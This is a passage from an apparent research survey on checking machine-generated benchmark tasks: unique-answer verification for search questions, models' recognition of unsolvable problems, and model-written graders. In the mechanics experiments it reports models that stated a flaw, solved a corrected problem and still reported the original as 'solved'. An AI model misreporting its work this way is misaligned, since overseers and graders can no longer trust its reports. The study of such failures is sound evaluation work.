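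Blurring makes questions harder. When Deng and colleagues removed it from their pipeline, a solver's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 78.8% on 3,000 questions. Some of that difference may come from ambiguity rather than difficulty.

### Why it is not enough that the answer fits

Suppose a generator blurs the first clue in the film question to "an actor who played a character whose surname is the title of a film". This describes Hardy, who played Locke, but also Cillian Murphy, who played the lead in *Oppenheimer*. Murphy appears with Oldman and Caine in all three of Christopher Nolan's Batman films, so the question now has three right answers, 2005, 2008 and 2012, but the grader accepts only 2012.

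A checker that tests the reference answer against every clue will find nothing wrong, because *The Dark Knight Rises* still fits all three. In general, let Cᵢ be the set of candidates that fit clue i. Making a clue vaguer while keeping it true replaces Cᵢ with a larger set that still contains the target, so the target stays in the intersection of the sets however vague the clues become. This check can therefore catch false clues but never overly vague ones.

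Blurring each clue slightly can greatly increase the number of wrong candidates that fit a question. Suppose there are a million possible targets and five independent clues, each of which fits one candidate in 20. The expected number of wrong candidates that fit all five clues is 1,000,000 × (1/20)⁵, or about 0.3. If blurring doubles the share of candidates that each clue fits, the expected number rises 32-fold, to 10. Real clues are not independent, and related clues usually leave more wrong candidates than this.

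Deng and colleagues report a draft question that described a politician through an institution headquartered in "a certain European capital", a partner institution founded in "a certain year", and a ministerial post in "a region". An unrelated person also fitted this description. The repaired version replaced the vague phrases with the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe, the mid-20th century and a federated state.

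Some pipelines simply ask a model whether the answer is unique. *MTA-Agent* (2026), a recipe for training agents that search with both text and images, gives GPT-5.1 the question, the answer and text from the source. A single prompt then asks five things, including whether the answer is correct, unique and stable over time. The source text can show that the answer fits, but any other answers that fit will usually be on other pages, so the model must judge uniqueness mostly from memory.

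The request for stability is sensible, because new answers can start to fit after a question has passed every check. Murphy, for example, has fitted the blurred clue above only since *Oppenheimer* came out in 2023.

### Conditions on the candidate sets

Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, write the requirement for a single answer into the construction of the question. Their pipeline starts with a set of core clues about a target t and lists the candidates that fit each one. The clues must satisfy

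t ∈ Cᵢ and |Cᵢ| ≥ τ for every core clue i, and ⋂ᵢ Cᵢ = {t}.

Each clue alone must leave at least τ candidates, so that no single clue reveals the answer, but together the clues must leave only the target. The pipeline also adds distractor clues, which are true of the target but fit even more candidates. The distractors don't count towards the condition.

The pipeline can test this condition on the first set of clues because it has listed the candidates. It then replaces the names in those clues with further descriptions, layer by layer. Pang and colleagues treat this blurring as a many-to-one map from entities to vaguer concepts. In the film example, the map sends Hardy and Murphy to the same description, so the clue's candidate set grows from Hardy's films to the films of everyone who fits that description.

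Pang and colleagues allow the intermediate descriptions to fit several candidates at each layer, as long as the whole question leaves only t. This is a good way to make a question hard, because a solver has to keep several possibilities open instead of working out one name at a time. But the original lists no longer settle whether the answer is unique. Pang and colleagues expect the clues retained in the finished question to leave a single answer, and the formal analysis in *FORT-Searcher* also assumes this, so the final wording still needs to be tested.

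Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoHoSearch*, get closer to computing the answer set. They built a graph of about 7.62 million Wikipedia pages and the 265 million links between them. For one type of question, they require three relations whose candidate sets share only the target. For another, a program searches the whole graph for any other group of entities with the same types and pattern of links. If it finds none, the answer is unique in the graph.

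That proof holds for Wikipedia's links but not necessarily for the question. A model then turns each link into a vague description, which may also fit entities that lack the link or have no Wikipedia page at all. Zhao and colleagues therefore test again for other possible answers after the question is written.

These conditions also leave little room for error. To prevent shortcuts, Chen and colleagues require that any two clues leave at least two possible answers, and Zhao and colleagues require that removing any one of the three relations leaves more than one candidate. So if blurring makes one clue in a three-clue question so vague that it excludes no candidates, the question will have more than one answer. A redundant clue would protect against this, but it would also give solvers a shortcut.

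### Searching for a rival answer

The most direct test is to look for a second answer. Pang and colleagues use two agents to check the final wording of each question. The Uniqueness Verifier looks for a similar entity that also satisfies the question, and if it finds one, the question goes back for repair. The Question Verifier solves the question from scratch and accepts it only if it reaches the reference answer with clear support from sources. Another solver then measures difficulty. If it fails, the pipeline labels the question hard but also sends it for another review of uniqueness and solvability. This seems right, since a solver can fail for many reasons.

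Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Marco DeepResearch*, start looking for rivals earlier, while the model is still choosing the clues. They see non-unique answers as a common result of blurring. Their loop has three roles:

- The Generator starts with two or three blurred constraints on the target.
- The Attacker searches for another entity that satisfies all of them.
- If the Attacker finds one, or if there are still too few constraints, the Analyzer adds constraints that separate the target from its rivals, and the Attacker tries again.

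The loop ends when the Attacker finds no rival and there are enough constraints, or after ten rounds. This design is useful because each rival shows which fact is missing. In the film example, if the Attacker found *The Dark Knight*, the Analyzer would add a fact true only of the 2012 film.

Each round of the loop adds a constraint that removes some rivals, which is why Zhu, Jia and colleagues argue that the loop converges. But it stops when the Attacker fails to find a rival, and this can happen while some remain. Suppose an attack finds an existing rival 80% of the time, and removing all the rivals takes three rounds of new constraints. The Attacker then has to succeed three times in a row, which happens 51% of the time. In the other 49%, the loop can stop early and approve a question that still has a rival. Requiring three failed attacks in a row before stopping would reduce this to about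 2%, if the attacks were independent.

The order of the steps is also a weakness. The attack works on the list of constraints, before a model turns them into a question and obscures key entities that might leak the answer. This last round of obscuring can make rival answers that the constraints had excluded valid again. A second pipeline in the same project, in which agents build questions by exploring the web, looks for alternative answers after the question is written.

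Chen and colleagues, who adopted their construction method from *Glasseek*, also test the finished question, using separate agents for difficulty and uniqueness. The difficulty agent sees only the question and tries it repeatedly, and its success rate must fall below a threshold. The uniqueness agent tries to solve the question and looks for other possible answers before it sees the reference answer and the evidence. This order matters because an agent that already knows the expected answer may judge every other candidate against it. The pipeline also drops clues until only two remain and looks for other answers and shortcuts, using only what the question reveals.

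Under the acceptance rule, a candidate that the agent can neither confirm nor rule out counts against the question, as does incomplete evidence. The pipeline tries to repair failed questions a limited number of times and discards those that still fail. Even so, Chen and colleagues claim only that the audit found no valid rival "within the inspected candidate scope". A checker that listed only dramas, for example, would miss a documentary featuring all three actors, which would be a rival answer even to the unblurred film question.

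The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler method where one independent model attempts each question and also checks it for uniqueness, leaks and shortcuts. This takes less compute, but a model that has just found an answer may not search thoroughly for another.

### Requiring solvers to agree

Lin and colleagues test whether each question has a single answer by checking that repeated attempts agree with the reference answer. One model first attempts the question several times, and then several different models attempt it. The pipeline discards the question if any run disagrees, but it repeats runs that failed because of a search or parsing error. Using different models is a sensible precaution, since a single model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

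This rule measures how often solvers return the reference answer, not whether that answer is unique. If solvers return it half the time, the other runs are mistakes when the question is sound but hard, but they may have found other valid answers when it is ambiguous. Both questions have the same chance of passing. The table gives the chances for eight independent runs under this rule and two alternatives.

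| Question | All eight runs give the reference answer | At least one does | At least one gives a valid rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, solved 90% of the time | 43% | over 99% | 0% |
| Sound, solved 50% of the time | 0.4% | over 99% | 0% |
| Sound, solved 10% of the time | under 0.1% | 57% | 0% |
| Two right answers, rival found 5% of the time | 66% | over 99% | 34% |

The ambiguous question in the last row is more likely to pass the full-agreement test than any of the sound ones. The test is good at rejecting questions whose valid answers are about equally easy to find, but bad at rejecting those where one answer is much easier to find than the other. It also discards nearly every hard but sound question.

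Results on questions that people have reviewed suggest that requiring a model to succeed every time would discard many sound questions. Medical experts checked all 140 questions in the benchmark that Lin and colleagues built, some of which came from existing benchmarks, and the best model they tested, GLM-5, averaged 58.57%. Requiring GLM-5 to always be right would have discarded at least 41% of the questions. On the 544 questions in *LoHoSearch*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the reference answer 9.3% of the time in a single attempt, and for 38.3% of questions in at least one of 16 attempts. Requiring all 16 attempts to succeed would have kept at most 9.3% of the questions.

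Zhao and colleagues use nearly the opposite rule. They wanted a hard benchmark, so they removed questions that a search agent answered correctly across several attempts. Lin and colleagues were mainly producing training data, for which losing good questions matters less than keeping bad ones, and they still kept tens of thousands of questions. Those questions are not trivial. In a sample of 500, counting only questions that an agent solved at least once, the agent averaged 27.2 tool calls, compared with 32.3 on BrowseComp.

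*REDSearcher* (2026), another system for training search agents, uses a looser rule. It keeps a question if at least one rollout gives the reference answer and the agent doesn't also find a plausible alternative that fits the clues. This keeps far more hard questions, and it checks the other answers against the clues instead of treating every disagreement as a defect. But it can catch only the alternatives that some rollout returns.

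### How many rollouts are enough?

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of 335 human-written questions about recent events, has the most thorough version of this test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.5 each attempted every question eight times with search tools, and the developers collected all the answers from these 32 rollouts per question. Three people then independently checked each candidate answer against all the clues, and a fourth reviewed their work. The developers removed a question if any candidate other than the intended answer fitted.

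I think it makes sense for models to propose candidate answers and people to judge them, because models produce candidates easily and people are probably better at deciding whether a candidate really fits. This also doesn't require the models to be right. On the finished benchmark, the four models averaged about 33% accuracy, so about 21 of 32 rollouts would miss the reference answer on a typical question. A rule requiring agreement would have discarded almost every question.

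Thirty-two rollouts are still a small sample. If each one independently has a 5% chance of returning a rival answer, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.95³², or about 19%. Getting this below 5% would take 59 rollouts. If the chance per rollout is only 1%, 32 rollouts miss the rival 72% of the time. So 32 rollouts without a rival are strong evidence only against rivals that a single rollout would return at least 9% of the time.

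Assuming independence is also optimistic, because models tend to search in similar ways. Suppose that half of all rivals each have a 10% chance of turning up in a rollout, whichever model is searching, and that no model ever finds the other half. The average chance is still 5%, but 32 rollouts now miss about 52% of rivals. More rollouts barely help, because the miss rate cannot fall below 50%.

The same project provides some evidence of such habits. Its developers traced where agents got the key information in their search queries on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document library. For every model, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from something it had retrieved, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. Models with similar training data will probably make similar guesses and overlook the same obscure candidates. *LiveBrowseComp*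 acknowledges that the procedure cannot guarantee uniqueness and may remove some valid questions.

Ordinary solvers also usually stop once they have an answer that seems to fit, so they find a rival answer only if they reach it before the intended one. An agent told to find a different answer, like those in *Glasseek* and *Bathys*, should be more likely to find a rival in each run. Measuring the difference would require questions with known rivals.

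### What human annotators found

Deng and colleagues conducted the most informative human check of machine-written search questions. Their pipeline runs a strong search agent on each draft question. If the agent solves it in fewer than 30 retrieval calls, a model makes the question harder. If the agent fails, a model narrows vague clues or restores missing ones. The pipeline revises each draft at most once.

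Three annotators with graduate-level research training then reviewed 50 questions from each of three groups: drafts accepted unchanged, easy drafts that the pipeline had made harder, and unsolved drafts that it had repaired. For the last two groups, they rated both versions of each question, before and after the change, without knowing which was which. They judged whether the reference answer was correct, whether the sources supported it, whether any plausible alternative fitted all the clues, and whether another reading of the wording led to a different answer.

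| Group | Version | Correct | Supported | Unique | Unambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted unchanged | Final | 96% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Too easy at first | Before | 98% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| | After | 94% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Unsolved at first | Before | 88% | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| | After | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% |

Non-unique answers were much more common among unsolved drafts than among accepted ones (28% against 6%), so failure to solve a draft is a warning sign. But 36 of the 50 unsolved drafts (72%) had a single answer, and discarding all 50 would have removed these along with the 14 that had more than one. Repairing the drafts worked better and raised the share with a unique answer to 90%.

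This group probably looks better than unsolved drafts in general, because it includes only the 40% of submitted drafts that the agent could solve after repair. The other 60% may have had more rival answers, or may just have been harder.

Making easy questions harder seems to have had the opposite effect. The share with a unique answer fell from 96% to 92%, and the share with unambiguous wording fell from 98% to 92%. Extra blurring would be expected to lower both shares, but in a group of 50 the drops amount to two and three questions, which could easily be chance. The other rates also come from small samples. A result of 94% on 50 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 98%.

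Human checks in other projects provide less evidence about uniqueness. Zhu, Jia and colleagues reviewed 100 questions and found a clear mismatch between question and answer in fewer than 10%. A question with two right answers has no such mismatch, so this review could have missed the defect that their Attacker looks for. For *REDSearcher*, annotators checked 500 questions for logical consistency and sufficient evidence, and more than 85% passed. Annotators also solved 47% of questions within 30 minutes, which is evidence that the questions can be solved but not that each has a single answer.

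Like the agents, people have difficulty proving that a question has no other correct answer. In *LoHoSearch*, annotators confirmed a unique answer for 70.8% of the questions. For the other 29.2%, they found no alternative after a thorough search but could not rule one out. Zhao and colleagues kept those questions in the benchmark and reported the two figures separately. The *FORT-Searcher* table has no such category, so its 94% may include questions for which the annotators found no alternative but could not rule one out.

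## Experiments on whether models recognise unsolvable problems

A checker should reject a task with missing or contradictory information. Testing whether language models notice such flaws is easier with short problems than with agent tasks, so most experiments in this section use short questions in science, mathematics and engineering. People wrote most of the original questions. Some flaws are natural mistakes, and researchers planted the others by hand, with a program or with a language model.

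The results depend heavily on the instructions in the prompt. In the *solve setting*, the model is told to answer the problem and has to raise any objection unprompted. In the *direct setting*, it is told to judge whether the problem is sound. Solvers in a task pipeline work in the solve setting, while a judge that reviews a task is closer to the direct setting. Some prompts fall between the two, telling the model to answer but allowing it to reply that there is no answer.

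### The know-act gap

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, compared the settings on the same questions. They collected science questions with natural errors from about 100 students, and two annotators judged each question. The test set has 1,000 questions that both annotators considered unsolvable or ill-posed. The table shows how often each model recognised the flaw.

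| Model | Asked to solve | Asked to solve or say what prevents an answer | Asked directly whether there is an issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

Ahn and colleagues call the difference between the first and last columns the know-act gap. The direct scores are less impressive than they look because the test set contains no sound questions, so a model that always answered "yes, there is an issue" would score 100%. The four models are also several generations old.

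To find out why models answer questions that they would reject if asked, Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies by hand. In each pair, GPT-4 had flagged the question in the direct setting but answered it in the solve setting. They found three main patterns:

- In about 35% of pairs, GPT-4 did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. One question has a deck with 543 club cards, of which Jake holds 561 and returns 111. GPT-4 answered that the deck then has 93.
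- In about 25%, it answered the part that could be answered. When a question stated that quenching is the same as tempering and then asked about enthalpy in metallurgy, GPT-4 explained enthalpy and ignored the false statement.
- In about 12%, it gave a helpful-looking guess or a general explanation instead of admitting that the question had no valid answer.

The other 28% or so fit none of these categories. The categories describe the replies rather than their causes, and they overlap. For example, a reply that works out an answer of 93 cards also avoids saying that the question makes no sense.

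Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap to models generating text one token at a time, which mixes the decision whether to answer with the answer itself. They therefore trained Qwen2.5-72B, on its own earlier outputs, to begin each reply by choosing between diagnosing the question and answering it. With no warning in the prompt, the model's recognition rate rose from 10.8% to 67.8%. This shows that training can close much of the gap, but it doesn't establish that token-by-token generation caused it.

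Their trained models still silently repaired some questions. In one, small gears weigh −2 kg, large gears weigh −5 kg, and an arm can lift −40 kg. The task is to find how many of each gear the arm can carry if it holds 12 in total. The model treated the weights as positive and answered eight small and four large. Even the repaired question has more than one answer, since seven small and five large gears also weigh less than 40 kg.

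### Why solvers can agree on an impossible problem

Silent repair matters to task pipelines because different solvers may make the same repair. Another of Ahn and colleagues' questions gives a classifier's accuracy (95%), precision (90%) and recall (85%) on balanced data, and asks for its F1 score. GPT-4 computed 0.874 from precision and recall, the only values the F1 formula uses. But on balanced data, that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88%, not 95%. Because the given facts contradict each other, no answer satisfies the instruction, yet nearly every competent solver will return 0.874. A pipeline that counts a matching rollout as proof of solvability would accept this question.

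*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of such repairs in recent models. Yang and Wang tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair consists of a valid problem and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption, for example by setting a load above the beam's collapse load. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million, and a third program confirmed the flaws in three of the five problem families.

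The models worked in the solve setting, with no warning about flaws, and ended each reply with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a flawed problem as rejected if the status was "cannot solve" or the model withheld an answer. Three recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject the flawed version in 12 of 90 replies. The model stated the flaw in all 12. In 11 of them, it then solved a corrected problem but reported the original as solved.

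Eight of those 11 replies concerned a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading that puts that end below its starting position. The models noted the conflict, ignored the gauge and gave the answer to the valid version. If a generator had introduced this flaw by accident and stored that answer as the reference, all eight replies would have passed, and GPT-6 Astra, which correctly rejected the problem, would have failed.

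A program that read only the status would miss the objection that a person would see in these replies. In five of the 11, the model mentioned the repair only in prose, not in the structured part of the reply. The same could happen with a checker whose output format allows only "pass" or "fail". In its reasoning, a judge might describe a flaw in the task, decide what the author must have meant, and then pass the task.

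GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed versions, and the seven models best at solving this type of problem missed only 13 of 210 between them, so the figure of 12 in 90 is not typical of the best models. Older models did much worse. Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Sonnet 5 rejected three, often running the right check but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Skill at solving problems did not fully predict skill at rejecting flawed ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed versions.

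A single run of a checker may also be unrepresentative. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed versions in three runs, then only 12 in a new run about a day later. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model had changed or its results normally vary this much.

### Warnings and the option to object

Yang and Wang also tested a prompt on nine of the pairs that told models to check for flaws. It replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Every model that had missed a flaw in these pairs rejected more of the flawed problems, and Opus 4.8 went from rejecting one to rejecting all nine. But five models also rejected more valid problems, up to three of the nine. GPT-5.5 handled both versions correctly in four pairs, down from seven.

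A later test left out the instruction to check and changed only the reporting format. The table compares its results with those from the ordinary prompt for four Claude models. Sonnet 5 has only 16 pairs because a usage limit stopped its run.

| Model | Flawed versions rejected | Valid versions solved | Valid versions wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 |
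| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 |

Over all 106 pairs, the new format raised the number of flawed versions rejected from 48 to 105 and the number of false alarms from one to four. The number of valid problems solved fell from 92 to 81, but a checker doesn't have to solve the task, so the false alarms matter more, and there were few of them. This is good evidence that a checker's output format should include a way to report what is wrong. The evidence comes from one company's models and five types of mechanics problem, which Yang and Wang selected partly because they were hard for Sonnet 5.

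### Signals inside the model

Some researchers have looked for signs that a model's internal states reflect a flaw its reply doesn't mention. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing or contradicting essential information. They trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of seven models. One probe predicts whether the problem is solvable, which they call the model's knowledge. The other predicts whether the model's response treats it as solvable, which they call verbalization.

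Both probes did better than chance. The knowledge probe scored between 0.66 and 0.87, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the prompt allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, the models gave it more often on unsolvable problems. This prompt also changed the verbalization signal much more often than the knowledge signal. In Gemma 4 31B, it flipped only the verbalization probe's prediction in 34.6% of cases and only the knowledge probe's in 6.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the figures were nearly equal, at 18.9% and 17.6%.

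These results fit the idea that permission to object mainly changes what a model reports, but "knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the probe detects. The probe was trained on the true labels, so it could be picking up traces that the editing left in the text, whether or not the model uses them. When Xiros and colleagues artificially strengthened the two signals in Gemma and Llama, the models did not object more often. Strengthening them at every step made a small Qwen model reject up to 60–80% of solvable problems, compared with about 1% normally. Strengthening them only where the knowledge probe indicated a flaw avoided most of these false alarms.

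Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, translated the same problems into French and Greek. A single probe trained on all three languages worked at least about as well as separate probes, which suggests that the internal signal is largely independent of language. With an ordinary solving prompt, even the two models that were best at rejecting unsolvable problems rejected only about 25% of them. Allowing "unsolvable" as an answer raised the rejection rate sharply in every language, but the models trained on many languages wrongly rejected solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English.

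The paper reports that multilingual models' verdicts match the internal signal less often in English, their strongest language, but the differences are small and Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern. Gemma's verdict matched the probe 61.2% of the time in English and 62.6% in Greek. Changing the prompt had a far larger effect. On unsolvable problems in English, allowing the answer "unsolvable" raised Gemma's agreement with the probe from 27.1% to 76.2%.

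### Training on unsolvable problems

Developers can also train a model to point out that a problem is unsolvable. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnsolvableQA, which pairs solvable and unsolvable puzzles and contest mathematics problems. For the puzzles, such as mazes and paths through graphs, programs prove that no solution exists. For mathematics, a language model plans a contradiction and writes a new problem around it. Another model then looks for the contradiction, and if it finds none, the pipeline shows it the plan and has it check again. The second check keeps problems whose flaws the model missed the first time. It may also let in some sound problems if the model accepts the plan uncritically, but people checked the test set.

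Peng and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning in the solve setting, with a special tag for "unsolvable". Models earned 1 point for a correct answer or a correct use of the tag, and lost half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. The share of unsolvable problems that Qwen3-4B detected rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on solvable ones from 43.4% to 69.4%.

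Most of this improvement came from puzzles of the same types as in training. On problems based on AIME, an American mathematics contest, detection rose only from 14.8% to 40.4%. Stronger models also missed many of the unsolvable AIME problems. Gemini 3 detected only 21.2% of them, although it solved 95.0% of the solvable ones. This is partly because the construction method deliberately keeps flaws that a strong model missed. But the result also shows that a model can be excellent at solving a type of problem and still be poor at noticing when one is unsolvable.

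When Peng and colleagues trained a smaller model only on solvable problems and penalised false alarms, its detection rate for unsolvable problems fell from 68.8% to 4.2%. When the training data included unsolvable problems, the same penalty reduced Qwen3-4B's detection rate only from 84.8% to 81.5% and slightly improved its accuracy on solvable problems. A developer who adjusts a checker's prompt to stop it from rejecting good tasks could make a similar mistake by not also testing it on bad ones.

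### Flaws that people made by accident

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *SOOHAK* by using real mistakes. While collecting problems from mathematicians and students for an advanced mathematics benchmark, they rejected some that were contradictory, lacked necessary assumptions or had no unique answer. They turned 99 of these into refusal questions. A model gets credit only if it identifies that the question is flawed, and a refusal that doesn't discuss the mathematics counts as wrong.

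GLM-5 did best, averaging 49.49%, followed by GPT-5 at 43.09%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 26.60%, and one large Qwen3 model at 2.69%. These models are all about a year old, and newer ones may do much better, as they did on the mechanics problems. The questions have no matched sound versions, so the scores don't measure how often models wrongly flag sound questions.

More computation did not reliably help with recognising unsolvable problems. When Son and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B more reasoning effort and a longer output limit, it solved 29.7% of the difficult sound problems at least once in three attempts, up from 18.5%. The share of refusal questions that it answered correctly at least once in three attempts fell from 60.6% to 55.6%, a difference of only five questions.

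GLM-5 recognised 49.49% of the flaws in an average attempt, but 73.74% in at least one of three attempts. A checker that rejects a task if any of several runs objects would therefore miss fewer flaws, but it would also reject more sound tasks, since a false alarm in any run would be enough.

Although people wrote these questions, their flaws resemble a generator's accidental errors more closely than planted contradictions do. The results also show how far the solve setting can fall short on hard material, but not how the same models would do if asked directly whether each question was sound.

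### Judging whether the supplied information is enough

Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, studied whether models can tell if a text contains enough information to answer a question, which is closer to a checker's job. Most of their datasets mix sufficient and insufficient texts. They compared asking GPT-4o directly with using a prompt that asks for an answer but allows "unanswerable". They also tested a two-step method, in which a small model gives five descriptions of the missing information, the program picks the most typical one, and GPT-4o checks whether that information is absent. The table shows accuracy on five of their 11 datasets.

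| Dataset | Direct question | Answer or say "unanswerable" | Name the gap, then check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (two-step factual questions) | 84.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| MuSiQue-Full (up to four steps) | 59.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| BBC (questions about news) | 63.9% | 66.9% | 78.8% |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 82.9% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval (only insufficient texts) | 78.1% | 69.0% | 57.6% |

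The direct question beat the "answer or decline" prompt on only five of the 11 datasets, whereas in Ahn and colleagues' results, asking directly beat a similar prompt by 40 to 66 percentage points. The difference between the test sets probably explains part of this. A prompt that makes a model more suspicious of everything will always score better on a set of faulty questions, but not necessarily on a mixed one. So the know-act gap may be partly a change in how readily models object, rather than in how well they tell flawed questions from sound ones.

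Asking for the specific gap worked better on questions that require inference, by more than ten points on the BBC set. It also gives the developer something to check. But the replies varied between runs. For a question about how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, the model replied in one run that the text gave the answer, and in another that it gave only the band's total earnings for the year.

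The two-step method scored low on the last two datasets mostly because the method and the labels differed on what counts as enough information. In one example, the question asks who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria, and the passage says that private and public companies operate trains there. The method accepted the passage because it treated the operators as owners. The dataset's label is "insufficient", because someone had removed the statement that the government owns the lines. After Jain and Garimella told the verifier to reject such inferences, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD v2 and 90.2% on FaithEval. The FaithEval gain is weak evidence, because every text in that set is insufficient and a stricter verifier can only score better. A task checker also needs an explicit rule on whether to allow such inferences, because readers can disagree about whether a task is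 underspecified when solving it requires a reasonable assumption.

### Do these results carry over to tasks with files and tools?

Short mathematics problems contain everything relevant in the prompt, whereas an agent task can have a clear instruction and still be flawed because of a locked file, a missing column or a tool that returns the wrong data. A checker may have to run the task to find the flaw. It is also harder to establish that a fact is missing when a solver could look in hundreds of files or on the web. The mathematics problems come without a grader or reference answer, so experiments on them cannot test whether a model would notice a faulty one, or whether seeing the reference answer would make it more willing to overlook a gap in the instruction. Yang and Wang gave their models no tools, and acknowledge that their results may not apply to an agent that can run calculations.

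Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested models on tasks with tools. They took tasks from four existing tool-use benchmarks and had three models complete them. They then removed every tool that all the successful runs had used, which produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. Human reviewers checked 283 of these and confirmed that over 94% were infeasible.

The instructions told nine other agents, some built on the same models, to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. The agents still went ahead with many infeasible tasks, with averages ranging from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. The kind of task made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead with 29.4% of the infeasible tasks from a benchmark of function calls, but with 99.1% of those from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Asking a model to judge feasibility therefore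 does not guarantee that it will notice a missing tool, at least when it also has to carry out the task. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average share of infeasible tasks attempted from 54.6% to 17.5%, which suggests that a separate checker could do better than a solver that checks its own task.

Cheng and colleagues also found that some models gave correct answers without the tools the tasks were meant to require, perhaps because they had seen the benchmarks in training. A pipeline would count such a rollout as proof that a broken task is solvable. The study did not measure how often agents wrongly refused feasible tasks, so a very cautious agent would score well.

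Later studies measure checkers' recall on real agent tasks directly, but matched pairs of solvable and unsolvable tasks would also allow a fair count of false alarms. *AM-Bench* (2026) could supply such pairs. It adapts 48 agent tasks from two existing benchmarks and adds six underspecified versions of each, made with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and reviewed by its developers. These versions remove information from the request, the tool descriptions or the tools' output. Running a checker on the 48 tasks and their 288 underspecified versions could show whether it notices missing information in the tools' output as often as in the request.

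## Experiments on graders that models write

A task with a clear question, all the files it needs and only one right answer is still useless if its grader rejects correct work. A checker that only reads the task may miss this problem, because an overly strict grader looks careful. Researchers have therefore run model-written graders on solutions they already knew to be right or wrong. The first experiments used tasks from existing benchmarks, which were built largely by people, and models wrote only the graders. In later experiments, on websites and desktop software, models wrote both the tasks and the graders.

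### How VerifierBench works

Yin and colleagues built VerifierBench from 222 tasks in six agent benchmarks. In 95 of them, the grader judges which functions an agent called; in 80, it judges what the agent did in an environment or the state it left behind; and in 47, it judges a change to a code repository. The model under test gets the same instruction and environment as a solver, and writes a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any attempt. It can make up solutions to test its program, but it does not get the reference solution.

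The finished grader then runs on about 22 hidden solutions per task, 4,993 in all. Of these, 1,566 are valid, made up of the 222 reference solutions and 1,344 variants that change the formatting or use another permitted approach. The other 3,427 are invalid. Most contain ordinary errors, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong value, and 798 are attacks designed to fool the grader. Without the valid variants, a grader that accepted only the reference solution would get full marks.

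The benchmarks' own graders can be wrong too, so Yin and colleagues screened them and the hidden solutions with six checks:

- The original grader must give every hidden solution the intended verdict.
- It must give the same verdict again when it reruns from the same starting state.
- Every recorded verdict must link to the exact solution and grader version that produced it.
- Two solutions that look identical to the grader cannot have opposite labels.
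- The hidden solutions must expose a grader that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
- When the researchers remove or alter one check in the original grader, at least one hidden solution must get a different verdict.

The screen removed 45 of the original 267 tasks. It removed all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. It also removed five function-calling tasks whose answer keys conflicted with the rules on default values, and three coding tasks whose graders misread test output or gave full credit for an empty report. A label can still be wrong after all six checks if the researchers and the original grader misread the task in the same way.

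To score a model, Yin and colleagues average two percentages over the tasks: the share of valid solutions accepted, A, and the share of invalid solutions rejected, R. The score is

A + R − 100.

A perfect set of graders scores 100. Graders that accept everything score 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and graders that reject everything also score 0. A grader that crashes or is missing gets no credit for either accepting or rejecting, so scores can be negative.

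The 19 models all ran in the same agent program and scored between 10.6 and 62.1. Their graders accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
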